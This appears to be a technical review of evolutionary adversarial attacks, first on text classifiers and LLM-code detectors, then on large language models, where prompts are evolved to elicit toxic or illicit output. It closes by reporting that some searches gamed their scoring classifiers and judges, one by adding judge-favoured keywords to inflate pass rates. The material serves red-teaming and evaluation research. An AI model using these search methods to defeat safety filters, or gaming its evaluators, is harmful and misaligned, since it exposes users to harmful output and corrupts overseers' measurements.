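These should be among the easiest texts to flip. When the classifier is more confident, edits that raise the true label's probability can still rank above edits that lower it slightly. Rewarding edits only for lowering that probability would solve the problem without extra computation.

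The other two objectives favour leaving the text unchanged. The attack seeds the population with the original text, so that text and lightly edited versions of it can survive for many generations. They can be useful parents, as the earlier NSGA-II example showed, but in a population of 64 they take places from texts that are closer to success.

To test whether this helps or hurts, one would have to run the same attack with $f_1$ as its only objective, keeping the word lists, mutations, population and final choice the same. Mathai and colleagues didn't do this. Their comparison with DeepWordBug changes all of these at once, so it cannot separate the effect of NSGA-II from the effects of better edits and a larger search.

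### The comparison with single-objective attacks

In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) called the results of the 2020 attack "significantly inferior" to those of single-objective attacks and objected that the attack still needs weights to choose the final text. They proposed HydraText, a multi-objective attack that uses neither NSGA-II nor weights.

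Their own experiments show how large the gap appears to be. Against a word-based LSTM on IMDB, the full attack by Mathai and colleagues succeeded on 42.7% of texts. Liu and colleagues attacked another word-based LSTM on IMDB with these results:

| Attack | Success | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, greedy | 70.5% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 121 |
| 2018 genetic attack | 82.4% | 10.1% | 0.71 | 2,440 |
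| TextFooler, greedy | 99.7% | 5.6% | 0.78 | 214 |
| Particle swarm | 99.9% | 4.5% | 0.77 | 2,929 |
| HydraText | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.84 | 1,176 |

The two LSTMs had similar accuracy on unedited reviews (90.4% and 89.8%), but they may not have been equally easy to fool. Liu and colleagues used only reviews of 10 to 100 words, while the overlap and word counts that Mathai and colleagues report imply an average of about 140 words. The HydraText experiments also used a convolutional network and BERT, neither of which corresponds to the other two classifiers that Mathai and colleagues used.

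Some differences favour the 2020 attack. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it changed more than 25% of a text's words, while Mathai and colleagues describe no such limit. But Liu and colleagues allowed up to 6,000 queries, probably more than the 2020 attack used.

The allowed substitutes may matter more than any of this. The particle swarm attack and HydraText use HowNet's sememes, whereas Mathai and colleagues required every substitute to pass a similarity test in two embeddings. In the earlier experiment by Yoo and colleagues, changing only the word list and filter moved one genetic algorithm's success rate by about 52 points, almost as much as the gap between 42.7% and the best attacks in the table. Liu and colleagues are right that the reported results are worse, but the comparison can't show that NSGA-II is the cause.

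### HydraText's alternative to weights

HydraText avoids a final weighting by treating all successful texts as equally good at fooling the model. In the score-based setting, its first objective is

$$f_1 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the label changes} \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. The second objective is to change as few words as possible. Semantic similarity only breaks ties between texts that are equal on both.

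In the earlier 100-word example, texts Q, C and F all fooled the target model, with 18, 20 and 35 changed words. NSGA-II put all three on the first front because C and F lowered the probability further. Under HydraText's rule, all three have $f_1 = 1$, so Q dominates the other two because it changes the fewest words. HydraText would keep Q, A, B and the unedited text, leaving Q as the only successful attack.

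HydraText keeps at most one text for each possible number of changed words. In each round, it picks one text at random and makes three children by changing an original word, restoring a changed word, and exchanging one substitute for another. A child survives if no text in the population dominates it. The method uses no crossover and is similar to SEMO, the simple algorithm that beat NSGA-II on most of the small problems in the previous section.

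The rule also works in the label-only setting, where an ordinary front can shrink to two points. If a text doesn't fool the model, HydraText sets $f_1$ to the number of words changed, while the second objective still favours fewer changes. Two failed texts with different numbers of changes then never dominate each other, so the search keeps both. Against BERT on IMDB, this version changed 3.95% of words, compared with 5.68% for the label-only genetic attack, and used 1,229 queries instead of 1,740. But across all the label-only tests, it needed 19.5% more queries on average.

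The fairest score-based comparison for HydraText is with the particle swarm attack, since both use the same source of substitutes. HydraText's advantage in success rate is negligible on IMDB, where both attacks succeed on nearly every text. Against BERT on AG News, HydraText succeeded on 75.0% of texts and the particle swarm on 66.4%. HydraText used an average of 1,357 queries and the swarm 5,126, which is close to the limit of 6,000, so the swarm may often have run out.

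These results are better evidence for a multi-objective attack than those from 2020, but they don't isolate the effect of the objectives. HydraText can restore original words, and in the label-only attacks, restoring words accounted for most of the reduction in changes. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that HydraText's high success rate comes from using several kinds of edit.

### NSGA-II and code detectors

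*Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) applies NSGA-II to classifiers that detect code written by language models. Its search, MIST, creates modified code for training such a detector. MIST starts with $N$ mutated copies of a code snippet, breeds new versions, and uses non-dominated sorting to choose which $N$ to keep.

Mutation can rename identifiers, such as variables, or alter the code's structure. Crossover applies only to the new names. If one parent renames three variables to $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the other renames them to $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, a child might use $a_1$, $b_2$ and $a_3$. Crossover treats each variable as one unit, however often it appears in the code. Cutting the snippet at an arbitrary point, as in the 2020 text attack, could give a variable different names before and after the cut and break the program.

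Meaning is also easier to preserve in code than in a movie review. Renaming a variable consistently, without clashing with another name, normally leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, whereas replacing a word in a review with a synonym can change what the review means.

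## OASIS: NSGA-II applied to sequences of attacks (2026)

OASIS, the 2026 method by Chen, Xiao and Liang, uses NSGA-II to evolve sequences of attacks, whereas the 2020 text attack used it to evolve edited texts. Each member of the population is an ordered list of three existing label-only attacks. If the first attack fails to produce a valid adversarial text, OASIS runs the second and, if that also fails, the third. The attacks are drawn from a set of seven: HQA-Attack, LeapAttack, LimeAttack, SSPAttack, TextHacker, TextHoaxer and VIWHard.

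The idea relies on complementarity, meaning that different attacks succeed on different texts. If two attacks each fool the target model on 40 of 100 texts, together they may fool it on between 40 and 80. On one movie-review sentence, HQA-Attack tried the word "harshly" and VIWHard tried "roughly", but both edits broke the quality limits. TextHacker then succeeded with "coldly". The result begins "coldly are now two signs", so passing the limits does not guarantee good English.

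A similar method already existed for images. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used NSGA-II to choose a sequence of image attacks, along with the strength and number of steps of each. Each attack starts from the image the previous one produced, so the changes build up. OASIS instead uses later attacks as a fallback for texts on which earlier ones failed.

### What the search optimises

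The search maximises the attack success rate and minimises the mean modification rate. Chen and colleagues measured both on 100 texts that a local model classified correctly, so the search sends no queries to the eventual target. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the words, required a semantic similarity of at least 0.9 and set a shared limit of 1,000 queries for the three attacks.

The order of the attacks matters because they share a query budget. If three attacks have 1,000 queries between them and the first uses 900 before failing, only 100 remain for the other two. With unlimited queries, the same three attacks would succeed on the same texts in any order, apart from chance.

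NSGA-II ran with a population of 30 for 10 generations. It applied crossover with a probability of 0.85 and mutation with a probability of 0.2. Ordinary crossover could put the same attack into a sequence twice, so OASIS uses an order-preserving version. In a simple form, the child keeps the first attack of one parent and fills the other places from the second parent, in order, skipping any attack it already has. Take these two parents:

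- HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer, SSPAttack
- VIWHard, HQA-Attack, TextHacker

The first child keeps HQA-Attack. It takes VIWHard from the second parent, skips HQA-Attack because it already has it, and takes TextHacker, which gives HQA-Attack, VIWHard, TextHacker. The second child keeps VIWHard and takes HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer from the first parent. If the algorithm had exchanged everything after the first place, the first child would have been HQA-Attack, HQA-Attack, TextHacker.

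Mutation either swaps two attacks in a sequence or replaces one with an attack not already in it. There are three possible swaps and 12 replacements, so one mutation can turn a sequence into any of 15 others.

### Choosing one sequence with TOPSIS

The search found a front of 11 sequences, but Chen and colleagues wanted a single one to use against every target model. They chose it with TOPSIS, a rule for ranking options that differ on several criteria. TOPSIS puts the criteria on a common scale and prefers the option closest to an ideal point, which combines the best value found on each criterion. The standard version also uses the distance from the worst point:

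$$C = \frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

Here $d^+$ is the distance to the ideal point, $d^-$ the distance to the worst point, and a higher $C$ is better.

Suppose the front has three sequences with these invented results. The scaled columns run from 0 (the worst value on the front) to 1 (the best).

| Sequence | Success rate | Modification rate | Scaled success | Scaled modification | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
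| P | 30% | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Q | 42% | 4% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| R | 45% | 6% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The ideal point, (1, 1), corresponds to 45% success and 3% modification, but no sequence achieves both. Q is 0.39 away from this point, while P and R are each 1 away, so TOPSIS selects Q.

TOPSIS still needs weights. The scaling makes three percentage points of modification count as much as 15 points of success, because those are the ranges on this front. If the search had also found a sequence with 46% success and 9% modification, six points of modification would count as much as 16 points of success. The relative importance of the two objectives therefore depends on which extreme sequences the search finds. As in the 2020 attack, though, the weighting comes only after the search.

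TOPSIS chose HQA-Attack, VIWHard, TextHacker, and Chen and colleagues used this sequence in all their main tests.

### Results on five models

The tests covered five target models and four datasets, with 1,000 texts per test and results averaged over three runs. One target was Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on each classification task. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate, then the modification rate, for attacks on Qwen2.5. HQA-Attack was the best single attack on all four datasets. The last column shows the better of two hand-built combinations that Chen and colleagues adapted from the OpenFact team.

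| Dataset | OASIS | HQA-Attack alone | Best hand-built combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, movie-review sentences | 42.0%, 6.8% | 37.5%, 6.9% | 41.6%, 6.7% |
| AG News | 41.2%, 6.0% | 40.4%, 4.0% | 37.1%, 6.3% |
| Yahoo | 56.5%, 4.4% | 55.8%, 2.4% | 46.1%, 3.9% |
| Yelp | 64.2%, 4.7% | 61.3%, 4.8% | 56.4%, 4.6% |

On Yahoo, OASIS has a success rate only 0.7 points higher than HQA-Attack's and changes nearly twice as many words. HQA-Attack would be the better choice for an attacker who wants to keep edits small.

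OASIS had a higher success rate than the best single attack on all 20 pairs of model and dataset. Its lead ranged from 0.3 to 15.8 points, with a median of 3.3.

A sequence is more useful in practice than these gaps suggest, because an attacker may not know which single attack will work best. When Qwen2.5 classified texts from instructions alone, without fine-tuning, HQA-Attack succeeded on only 16% to 19% of texts, while LimeAttack, the best single attack in that setting, succeeded on 38% to 54%. The OASIS sequence still reached 40% to 60%, although it starts with HQA-Attack and does not include LimeAttack. Its second attack, VIWHard, probably accounted for most of the sequence's successes, since it succeeded on 36% to 45% of texts by itself.

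The largest lead, 15.8 points, came on SST-2 against a convolutional network. SST-2 sentences are so short that a much simpler attack could be competitive. The 10% limit allows only one change in a sentence of 10 to 19 words. With 50 substitutes per word, as in PivotAttack, a 19-word sentence has at most 950 edited versions, so an attacker could try them all within 1,000 queries. No search limited to the same substitutes could succeed on more of these sentences. Comparing OASIS with this exhaustive attack would show how much of its lead comes from single attacks missing a one-word change that works. The rest could come from the attacks' different word lists.

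#### Is it complementarity or a second chance?

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to complementarity between the attacks, and one of their controls supports this. A random sequence of SSPAttack, LimeAttack and VIWHard succeeded on 42.6% of Yahoo texts against fine-tuned Qwen2.5. Alone, the three attacks succeeded on 19.4%, 22.1% and 20.7%. If their successes were independent, running all three with a full query budget each would succeed on about 50%. The sequence came fairly close while sharing one budget across the three attacks.

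However, many of these attacks make random choices, so running the same attack again may also succeed on texts where the first run failed. A second run of HQA-Attack, for example, would start from different random substitutions. OASIS never repeats an attack within a sequence. A control that restarted HQA-Attack within the same 1,000 queries would show how much of the gain requires different attacks.

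### What the ablations test

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of OASIS and compared its sequence with simpler choices. These are the success rates against fine-tuned Qwen2.5:

| How they chose the sequence | Sequence | SST-2 | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | HQA-Attack, VIWHard, TextHacker | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| Success rate as the only objective | VIWHard, HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer | 40.8% | 27.3% |
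| Random search instead of NSGA-II | VIWHard, TextHoaxer, SSPAttack | 41.2% | 28.1% |
| Random picks from the front instead of TOPSIS | average of ten picks | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Three best single attacks on the local texts | HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer, SSPAttack | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| Random sequence | SSPAttack, LimeAttack, VIWHard | 34.5% | 42.6% |

The large differences on Yahoo rest on just one sequence from the success-only search and one from the random search, both of which begin with VIWHard. Each sequence does worse on Yahoo than one of its later attacks does alone (HQA-Attack reaches 55.8% and TextHoaxer 36.3%), most likely because VIWHard uses much of the shared budget first. On SST-2, where the texts are shorter and need fewer queries, the same two sequences come within 1.2 points of OASIS.

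The success-only result is weak evidence for using two objectives. Unless there are ties, the sequence with the highest success rate is an endpoint of the Pareto front, so a two-objective search that finds the whole front also finds this sequence. If both searches worked properly, the sequence VIWHard, HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer did at least as well as the OASIS sequence on the 100 local texts, but it did less than half as well on Yahoo. The ablation mainly shows that a ranking on 100 local texts may not hold on another dataset.

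A hundred texts are also too few to distinguish reliably between good sequences. At a true success rate of 40%, the standard error is about five percentage points. A search that picks the highest of many such measurements will tend to pick a sequence whose measured success rate is higher than its true rate. TOPSIS may reduce this risk by avoiding the extremes of the front, but one chosen sequence is not enough evidence to show that it does.

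The comparison without TOPSIS has another problem. Some sequences are on the front because they change few words, and their lower success rates pull down the average of the random picks, so it is unsurprising that a compromise sequence beats that average. More surprisingly, the random sequence in the last row, chosen without any search, also beat it on Yahoo, 42.6% to 38.8%.

The list of the three best single attacks is also a weak control. SSPAttack was among the best on the local texts, but on Yahoo it had the lowest success rate of the seven attacks. Chen and colleagues also found that HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack mostly succeeded on the same local texts, so combining them added little.

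### Only 210 possible sequences

The case for NSGA-II is weakest when one counts the possibilities. There are seven choices for the first attack, six for the second and five for the third:

$$7 \times 6 \times 5 = 210$$

A population of 30 over 10 generations allows about 300 evaluations. Chen and colleagues could have tested all 210 sequences once with fewer evaluations. At up to 1,000 queries for each of 100 texts, that would take at most 21 million queries to the local model, compared with up to 30 million for 300 evaluations.

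Full enumeration would find the exact Pareto front for the measured scores. NSGA-II doesn't guarantee this and may evaluate the same sequence repeatedly. With the published settings, a child has a 12% chance of undergoing neither crossover nor mutation, which makes it a copy of a parent. A program could store past results to avoid evaluating copies again, but it would have at most 210 results to store.

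This also makes the random-search ablation hard to interpret. If random search had 300 evaluations and never repeated a sequence, it would try all 210 and find the optimal front. Even with repetition, it would try about 160 of them on average and have only a 24% chance of missing any particular one. Its poor result on Yahoo could therefore come from fewer evaluations, an unlucky draw or random variation in the attacks' scores, none of which would show that crossover and non-dominated sorting are useful here.

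Testing every sequence may take even fewer queries. If each attack starts from the original text, one can run all seven attacks once on each of the 100 texts, using at most 700,000 queries, and record when each run finds a valid edit or gives up. Those 700 runs would be enough to calculate the result of any sequence under a shared budget. This method would fail if an attack used information from the previous one or changed its behaviour according to the number of queries left.

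Mao and colleagues had a better reason to use a search algorithm, because their search space was large. For attacks with a fixed limit on the change to any pixel, each step in a sequence could be one of six attacks or no attack, with eight possible strengths and eight possible numbers of iterations. A sequence of three therefore had $(8 \times 8 \times 7)^3$ possible settings, or about 90 million. The best of 100 random sequences left the target model with 52.09% accuracy, while the sequence from NSGA-II left it with 49.18%. But random search took eight hours and NSGA-II took three GPU-days, so the comparison favours NSGA-II. Their published score also combines failed attacks and the amount of computation into one weighted sum, which reduces non-dominated sorting to an ordinary ranking.

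### A sequence that does worse than its first attack

HQA-Attack alone succeeds on 55.8% of Yahoo texts against fine-tuned Qwen2.5, but running HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack in that order succeeds on only 49.5%. Adding the other two attacks should not lower the success rate if HQA-Attack can use all 1,000 queries and the others run only when it fails. The 6.3-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error for 1,000 texts is about 1.6 points even for a single run.

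The modification rates show the same problem. HQA-Attack alone changes 2.4% of the words in its successful Yahoo texts, while the OASIS sequence changes 4.4%. Chen and colleagues explain OASIS's higher modification rate relative to the 49.5% sequence by saying that its additional successes are harder texts, which need more changes. That is plausible when the success rates differ by seven points, but OASIS succeeds on only 0.7 points more texts than HQA-Attack alone. Even if every additional text reached the 10% limit, the average would rise only to about 2.5%. HQA-Attack must therefore behave differently inside the sequence, or the two tests must differ in some other way.

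Perhaps OASIS gives each attack only part of the query budget. HQA-Attack starts with a heavily edited text and needs queries to bring it closer to the original. In Guo and colleagues' tests against BERT on Yelp reviews, its modification rate fell from 23.7% with 200 queries to 12.9% with 600. If OASIS stopped HQA-Attack early, more of the attack's texts would still exceed the 10% limit and count as failures.

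Another possibility is that the sequence accepts the first text that meets the limits, whereas HQA-Attack alone keeps improving that text. This would explain the higher modification rate but not the lower success rate. Chen and colleagues compare the 49.5% sequence only with OASIS and do not discuss why it does worse than HQA-Attack alone. They say that later attacks receive no extra queries, but this does not explain the lower success rate, because the first attack could still use all 1,000 queries in a shared budget.

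OASIS's lead of 0.7 points on Yahoo is poor evidence that VIWHard and TextHacker add anything to a full run of HQA-Attack on that dataset. A count of successes and queries for each attack in the sequence would show whether they do.

### Success rates across the 2026 papers

Two other 2026 papers on label-only attacks show how strongly success rates depend on the limits. Guo and colleagues (LBA) and Liang and colleagues (PivotAttack) both attacked BERT classifiers of short movie reviews (MR) with 100 queries per text. Guo and colleagues set no limit on the number of changed words, while Liang and colleagues used a base limit of 10%. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the modification rate.

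| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 genetic attack | 93.6%, 27.2% | 36.6%, 5.3% |
| TextHoaxer | 93.6%, 16.9% | 37.0%, 4.9% |
| LeapAttack | 93.6%, 17.0% | 37.6%, 5.0% |
| The paper's own attack | 93.6%, 12.4% | 47.5%, 5.9% |

The success rates in the middle column are identical because all four attacks share a random start and no later limit rejects their texts. Only the modification rate is useful for comparing the attacks in that column. In the last column, an attack must also bring its edits under the limit to succeed, so better refinement raises the success rate.

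The same dependence appears at 1,000 queries. In the original experiments by Liu and colleagues, which did not limit edits, HQA-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on Yahoo to 0.8%, so it succeeded on about 99% of the texts BERT had classified correctly. Under OASIS's limits, HQA-Attack succeeded on 55.6% of Yahoo texts against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

Even papers by overlapping teams are hard to compare. Liang and Xiao worked on both OASIS and PivotAttack, and both papers tested fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo. These are the success rates for the five attacks that appear in both sets of results and belong to OASIS's seven:

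| Attack | PivotAttack paper, 100 queries | OASIS paper, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 41.3% | 22.1% |
| TextHacker | 45.5% | 23.3% |
| LeapAttack | 42.7% | 46.7% |
| TextHoaxer | 40.8% | 36.3% |
| VIWHard | 44.3% | 20.7% |

Four of the five attacks did better with a tenth of the queries. Extra queries should not make an attack less successful, so something else must differ between the two papers. OASIS's minimum similarity of 0.9 is a likely cause, since Liang and colleagues list no minimum similarity among their settings. The fine-tuned models or the sampled texts may also differ. VIWHard's rate differs by 23.6 points between the papers, far more than OASIS's lead over the best single attack in any of its 20 tests.

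## Evolving test prompts for large language models (2025 and 2026)

The attacks described so far start from an input with a known correct answer and try to keep its meaning. Safety testers usually have no such input. They look for any prompt that makes a large language model write something harmful, whatever its wording, so their search does not use modification rate or semantic similarity to an original.

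The fitness function also changes, because the target model returns text instead of label probabilities. The tester passes each response to a separate classifier, which gives it a graded score for harm that the search tries to raise. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a different response and score the next time.

A language model can also edit the prompts. Synonym lists only allow word swaps, but a language model can rewrite a whole question and keep it grammatical. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) built EvoTox, a simple search of this kind. It starts each round with one prompt, uses a language model to write five rephrasings, sends them to the target model and keeps the best, unless the parent scored higher. Ten rounds take 50 queries. Corbo and colleagues left out crossover because they saw no natural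 way to recombine two meaningful prompts.

EvoTox reached higher toxicity scores than every baseline, and an EvoTox run beat a run of any given baseline in more than 90% of random pairings. But the baselines used existing prompts or other attack methods, and none used the rephrasing model without selection. Each rephrasing request also asked for a particular kind of offensive content, so 50 independent rephrasings of the starting prompt might have done almost as well.

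### How ToxSearch works

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) used a full population and reintroduced crossover. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and a second copy of the model wrote the prompts. Fitness was the toxicity score, from 0 to 1, that Google's Perspective API gave the target's response. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Each run started from the same 100 questions, drawn from two datasets of harmful questions, and lasted 50 generations.

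ToxSearch is a steady-state algorithm, which here means that new prompts join the existing population instead of replacing it. After each generation, it compares every score $s$ with the best score so far, $S$:

$$\text{elite if } s \geq 0.7\,S, \qquad \text{removed if } s \leq 0.03\,S$$

If the best score is 0.40, prompts that score at least 0.28 are elites and those at or below 0.012 leave the population. The rest stay as non-elites, so the population can grow. Shelar and Desell first tried a fixed population size, but the search quickly settled on a single topic and found no toxic responses.

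The algorithm normally picks one elite and one non-elite at random as parents. If the best score has not improved for five generations, it adds a second non-elite to widen the search. If average fitness is falling, it adds a second elite instead. It then applies all ten mutations to each parent and both crossovers to each pair. Two parents give 22 attempts and three give 36, so a run makes between 1,100 and 1,800 attempts, of which 9% to 17% are crossovers.

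The smallest mutations replace one word with a synonym, an antonym or another word that fits the context. Antonyms are acceptable here because there is no correct label to preserve. Other mutations negate the question, add typos, or translate it into Hindi and back. Broader ones paraphrase the question, change its style or add a harmful theme. The last mutation, informed evolution, comes from EvoTox and shows the prompt-writing model the ten highest-scoring prompts, with their scores, and asks for a new one.

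Two unrelated prompts have no matching positions, so crossover can't choose randomly between the parents at each position. Semantic-similarity crossover splits both parents into sentences, pairs those whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and puts the paired sentences into one child. For example, "How do I store coffee beans?" and "How do I keep ground coffee fresh?" might become a prompt that asks both questions. Semantic fusion asks the language model to merge the parents into a single question, such as "How should I store coffee after grinding it?"

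### Which operators yielded most

Shelar and Desell ran the search ten times and counted how often each operator produced an elite. An attempt was invalid if, for instance, the prompt-writing model refused or returned something other than a question.

| Operator | Invalid attempts | Elites per 100 attempts | Elites per 100 new, valid prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed evolution | 44.0% | 8.3 | 15.0 |
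| Antonym | 4.8% | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Synonym | 12.6% | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Word chosen from context | 28.0% | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Negation | 18.4% | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Back-translation | 20.1% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Added theme | 39.3% | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Typos | 53.6% | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Paraphrase | 40.2% | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Change of style | 40.6% | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Semantic-fusion crossover | 55.7% | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Semantic-similarity crossover | 0.0% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

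Shelar and Desell conclude that small word-level edits make the best use of a fixed budget and that testers should use informed evolution sparingly because its results vary so much. But if the aim is to find elites, informed evolution did best in their tests. It produced the most elites per attempt, even counting its many failures, and about twice as many per valid prompt as synonyms or antonyms. Its score changes also varied slightly less, with a standard deviation of 0.11 compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for the other mutations. Its average fall in score was the largest, at 0.18 compared with 0.06 to 0.08, but they measured that fall from the best of the ten prompts it was shown. They measured the other mutations against the parent, which is an easier comparison.

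Word-level edits produced more usable prompts, but most of these were not elites. The ranking is also uncertain. After correction for 66 pairwise comparisons, the only statistically significant difference in elites per attempt was that choosing words from context outperformed semantic-similarity crossover.

The two crossovers produced the fewest new prompts per attempt. Semantic-similarity crossover never produced an invalid prompt, but only about 23% of its attempts produced a new one. The rest presumably duplicated existing prompts or found no sentences to pair. Crossover can also produce a prompt that scores far lower than either parent. In one example from *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), semantic-similarity crossover joined two nearly identical questions that each scored 0.48, and the resulting prompt scored 0.01.

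Every operator lowered the score on average, so the search can only advance by keeping the rare improvements. Part of this decline probably comes from selecting prompts that scored high by luck, as in the OASIS search. ToxSearch scores each prompt only once, so the children of a lucky elite tend to score lower even if the edit made no difference. At least a third of the parents were elites, but only 7% of the new prompts from synonym replacement were, so at most about a fifth of one-word edits to an elite produced another elite. In another example from the 2026 paper, adding a hyphen to a question raised its score from 0.10 to 0.16. Scoring each elite several times would show how many became elites by luck.

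### How far toxicity fell on other models

Shelar and Desell collected 437 different elite prompts and sent each one once to six other models.

| Model | Mean toxicity score | Refused or invalid responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 0.342 | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.2% |
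| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 43.9% |

The mean fell by 30–54%. The paper concludes that transfer was strongest within the Llama family, but Qwen and Mistral had the highest means. Refusals may explain the mismatch. If the means include refusals and these scored close to zero, the prompts that Llama 3.2 3B answered averaged about 0.28, more than Qwen's 0.24. The smaller Llama models may refuse more often but respond much like the source model when they answer.

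The fall is probably overstated. The source scores appear to be the ones that made these prompts elites, and Shelar and Desell kept the highest score where a prompt had several. The other models each got one fresh attempt. Some prompts would also have scored lower on a second try with Llama 3.1 8B, so without that retest one can't tell how much of the fall comes from changing the model.

Most of these responses were also not very toxic by Perspective's measure. The source scores had a mean of 0.342 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so at least 90% of them must be below 0.5.

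### Speciation

A search that breeds from its highest-scoring prompts can end up with many versions of one prompt. Speciation is meant to prevent this by dividing the population into groups of similar prompts, called species, and using these groups when choosing parents.

In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026), Shelar and Desell report a peak toxicity of 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and a wider range of topics with species. But they ran each version only five times and gave both the same number of generations, which does not guarantee the same number of queries. When they later compared the two at about 1,000 evaluations, with seven runs each, they found no significant difference in peak toxicity or in either of two diversity measures.

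That later comparison also included RainbowPlus, which keeps prompts in a fixed grid of risk categories and attack styles. The most toxic prompts from RainbowPlus were more spread out in embedding space than those from either version of ToxSearch, but the ToxSearch version with species formed more separate clusters. The diversity ranking of these methods therefore depends on how diversity is measured.

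#### How the November 2026 study formed species

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested two measures of similarity and two ways of forming groups. The first measure uses sentence embeddings $e_p$ and $e_q$ of length 1:

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1 - e_p \cdot e_q}{2}$$

Two prompts count as close if this value is at most about 0.10, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.8. The second measure uses a model that estimates whether one text implies another, and counts two prompts as close if the model estimates that each implies the other.

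In leader-follower grouping, the fittest prompt in a species is its leader, and a new prompt joins the nearest leader's species if it is close enough. The other method, incremental DBSCAN, links prompts through their neighbours. Suppose prompts A and B are 0.08 apart, as are B and C, while A and C are 0.15 apart. If A is the leader and 0.15 is too far to join, leader-follower grouping leaves C out, but DBSCAN can put all three in one species because B connects them.

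Such chains can join unrelated topics. On a test archive of 3,139 prompts, DBSCAN with the implication measure put 96% of grouped prompts into one species, and 81% of grouped prompts were off-topic for their species. With embeddings, 1.7% were off-topic.

The algorithm normally picks parents from one randomly chosen species. When average fitness stops rising, it picks the best prompt from the best species and two others from the same species. When the best score stops rising, it picks one parent from each of three random species. A species that goes seven generations without improvement stops supplying parents. Prompts that belong to no species can still become parents.

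#### Results at equal budgets

Each configuration had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, all starting from the same 50 prompts. Fitness was OpenAI's moderation score for illicit content, with a 15% penalty for refusals, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier toxicity scores. The last column is the mean fitness of a run's 50 best prompts.

| Search | Species at the end (median) | Top-50 fitness (median) |
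|---|---|---|
| No species | none | 0.60 |
| Embeddings, leader-follower | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader-follower | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, DBSCAN | 2 | 0.80 |

All four versions with species had a higher median fitness than the search without them. However, in a typical run of one of the two best versions, a single species held 99.5% of the grouped prompts, so its higher fitness is hard to attribute to keeping different prompts apart. It may come from other differences, such as which prompts could become parents. The apparent advantage of DBSCAN over leader-follower grouping is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the difference include zero with both similarity measures.

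The 50 best prompts became more alike in every configuration as the search went on, and neither grouping method consistently slowed this. Having more species did not reliably make the top prompts more varied.

The best evidence for speciation is topic coverage. With embeddings and DBSCAN, 21 species had a best prompt that scored above 0.9, and these species covered 20 topics. With the implication measure and DBSCAN, 70 ungrouped prompts scored that high but covered only seven topics, and 34 of them related to the same starting question. However, these counts appear to pool all ten runs, which would mean only about two such species per run. The 20 topics may therefore largely reflect differences between runs, and a single run may cover fewer.

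### Grouping by similarity and crowding distance

Crowding distance, which NSGA-II uses to keep survivors spread out, depends only on objective values. If responses to a cooking prompt and a football prompt both score 0.50 for toxicity and 0.40 for insults, the prompts occupy the same point, and NSGA-II may discard one even though they reveal different failures. Two paraphrases of the cooking prompt would count as far apart if their scores differed widely. Grouping prompts by similarity would put the paraphrases together and separate the cooking prompt from the football prompt.

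When toxicity is the only objective, crowding distance has almost no effect because each front contains a single prompt unless there are ties. Researchers have also applied NSGA-II to prompts with success, relevance and detectability as objectives. Even with these objectives, a good spread along the front does not guarantee a variety of topics.

The version of ToxSearch that Shelar and Desell tested at 1,000 evaluations uses NSGA-II to decide which ungrouped prompts to keep when their pool grows too large. The objectives are toxicity and average distance from the species leaders. The distance objective favours unusual content, but it reduces content to one number. Two prompts on different topics can have the same average distance, and if their toxicity scores also matched, crowding distance would treat them as near neighbours.

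Similarity grouping has its own weakness, as the implication measure showed: it is only as good as the model that judges similarity.

### Errors in the scoring classifier

A search that selects prompts by a classifier's score also selects for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier scores 1% of harmless responses high enough to give their prompts elite status. Among 1,000 harmless responses, about ten would make their prompts elites by mistake, and the search would then breed more prompts like those.

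*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the first version of Rainbow Teaming, an earlier system that evolves varied test prompts, used a reward model to classify responses as safe or unsafe. The search found prompts that led the reward model to misclassify responses, rather than prompts that made the target respond unsafely. The developers switched to a judge that compares responses, which was less prone to such errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that optimises prompts added a fixed introduction to every answer, containing keywords that its judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without any real improvement in the answers.

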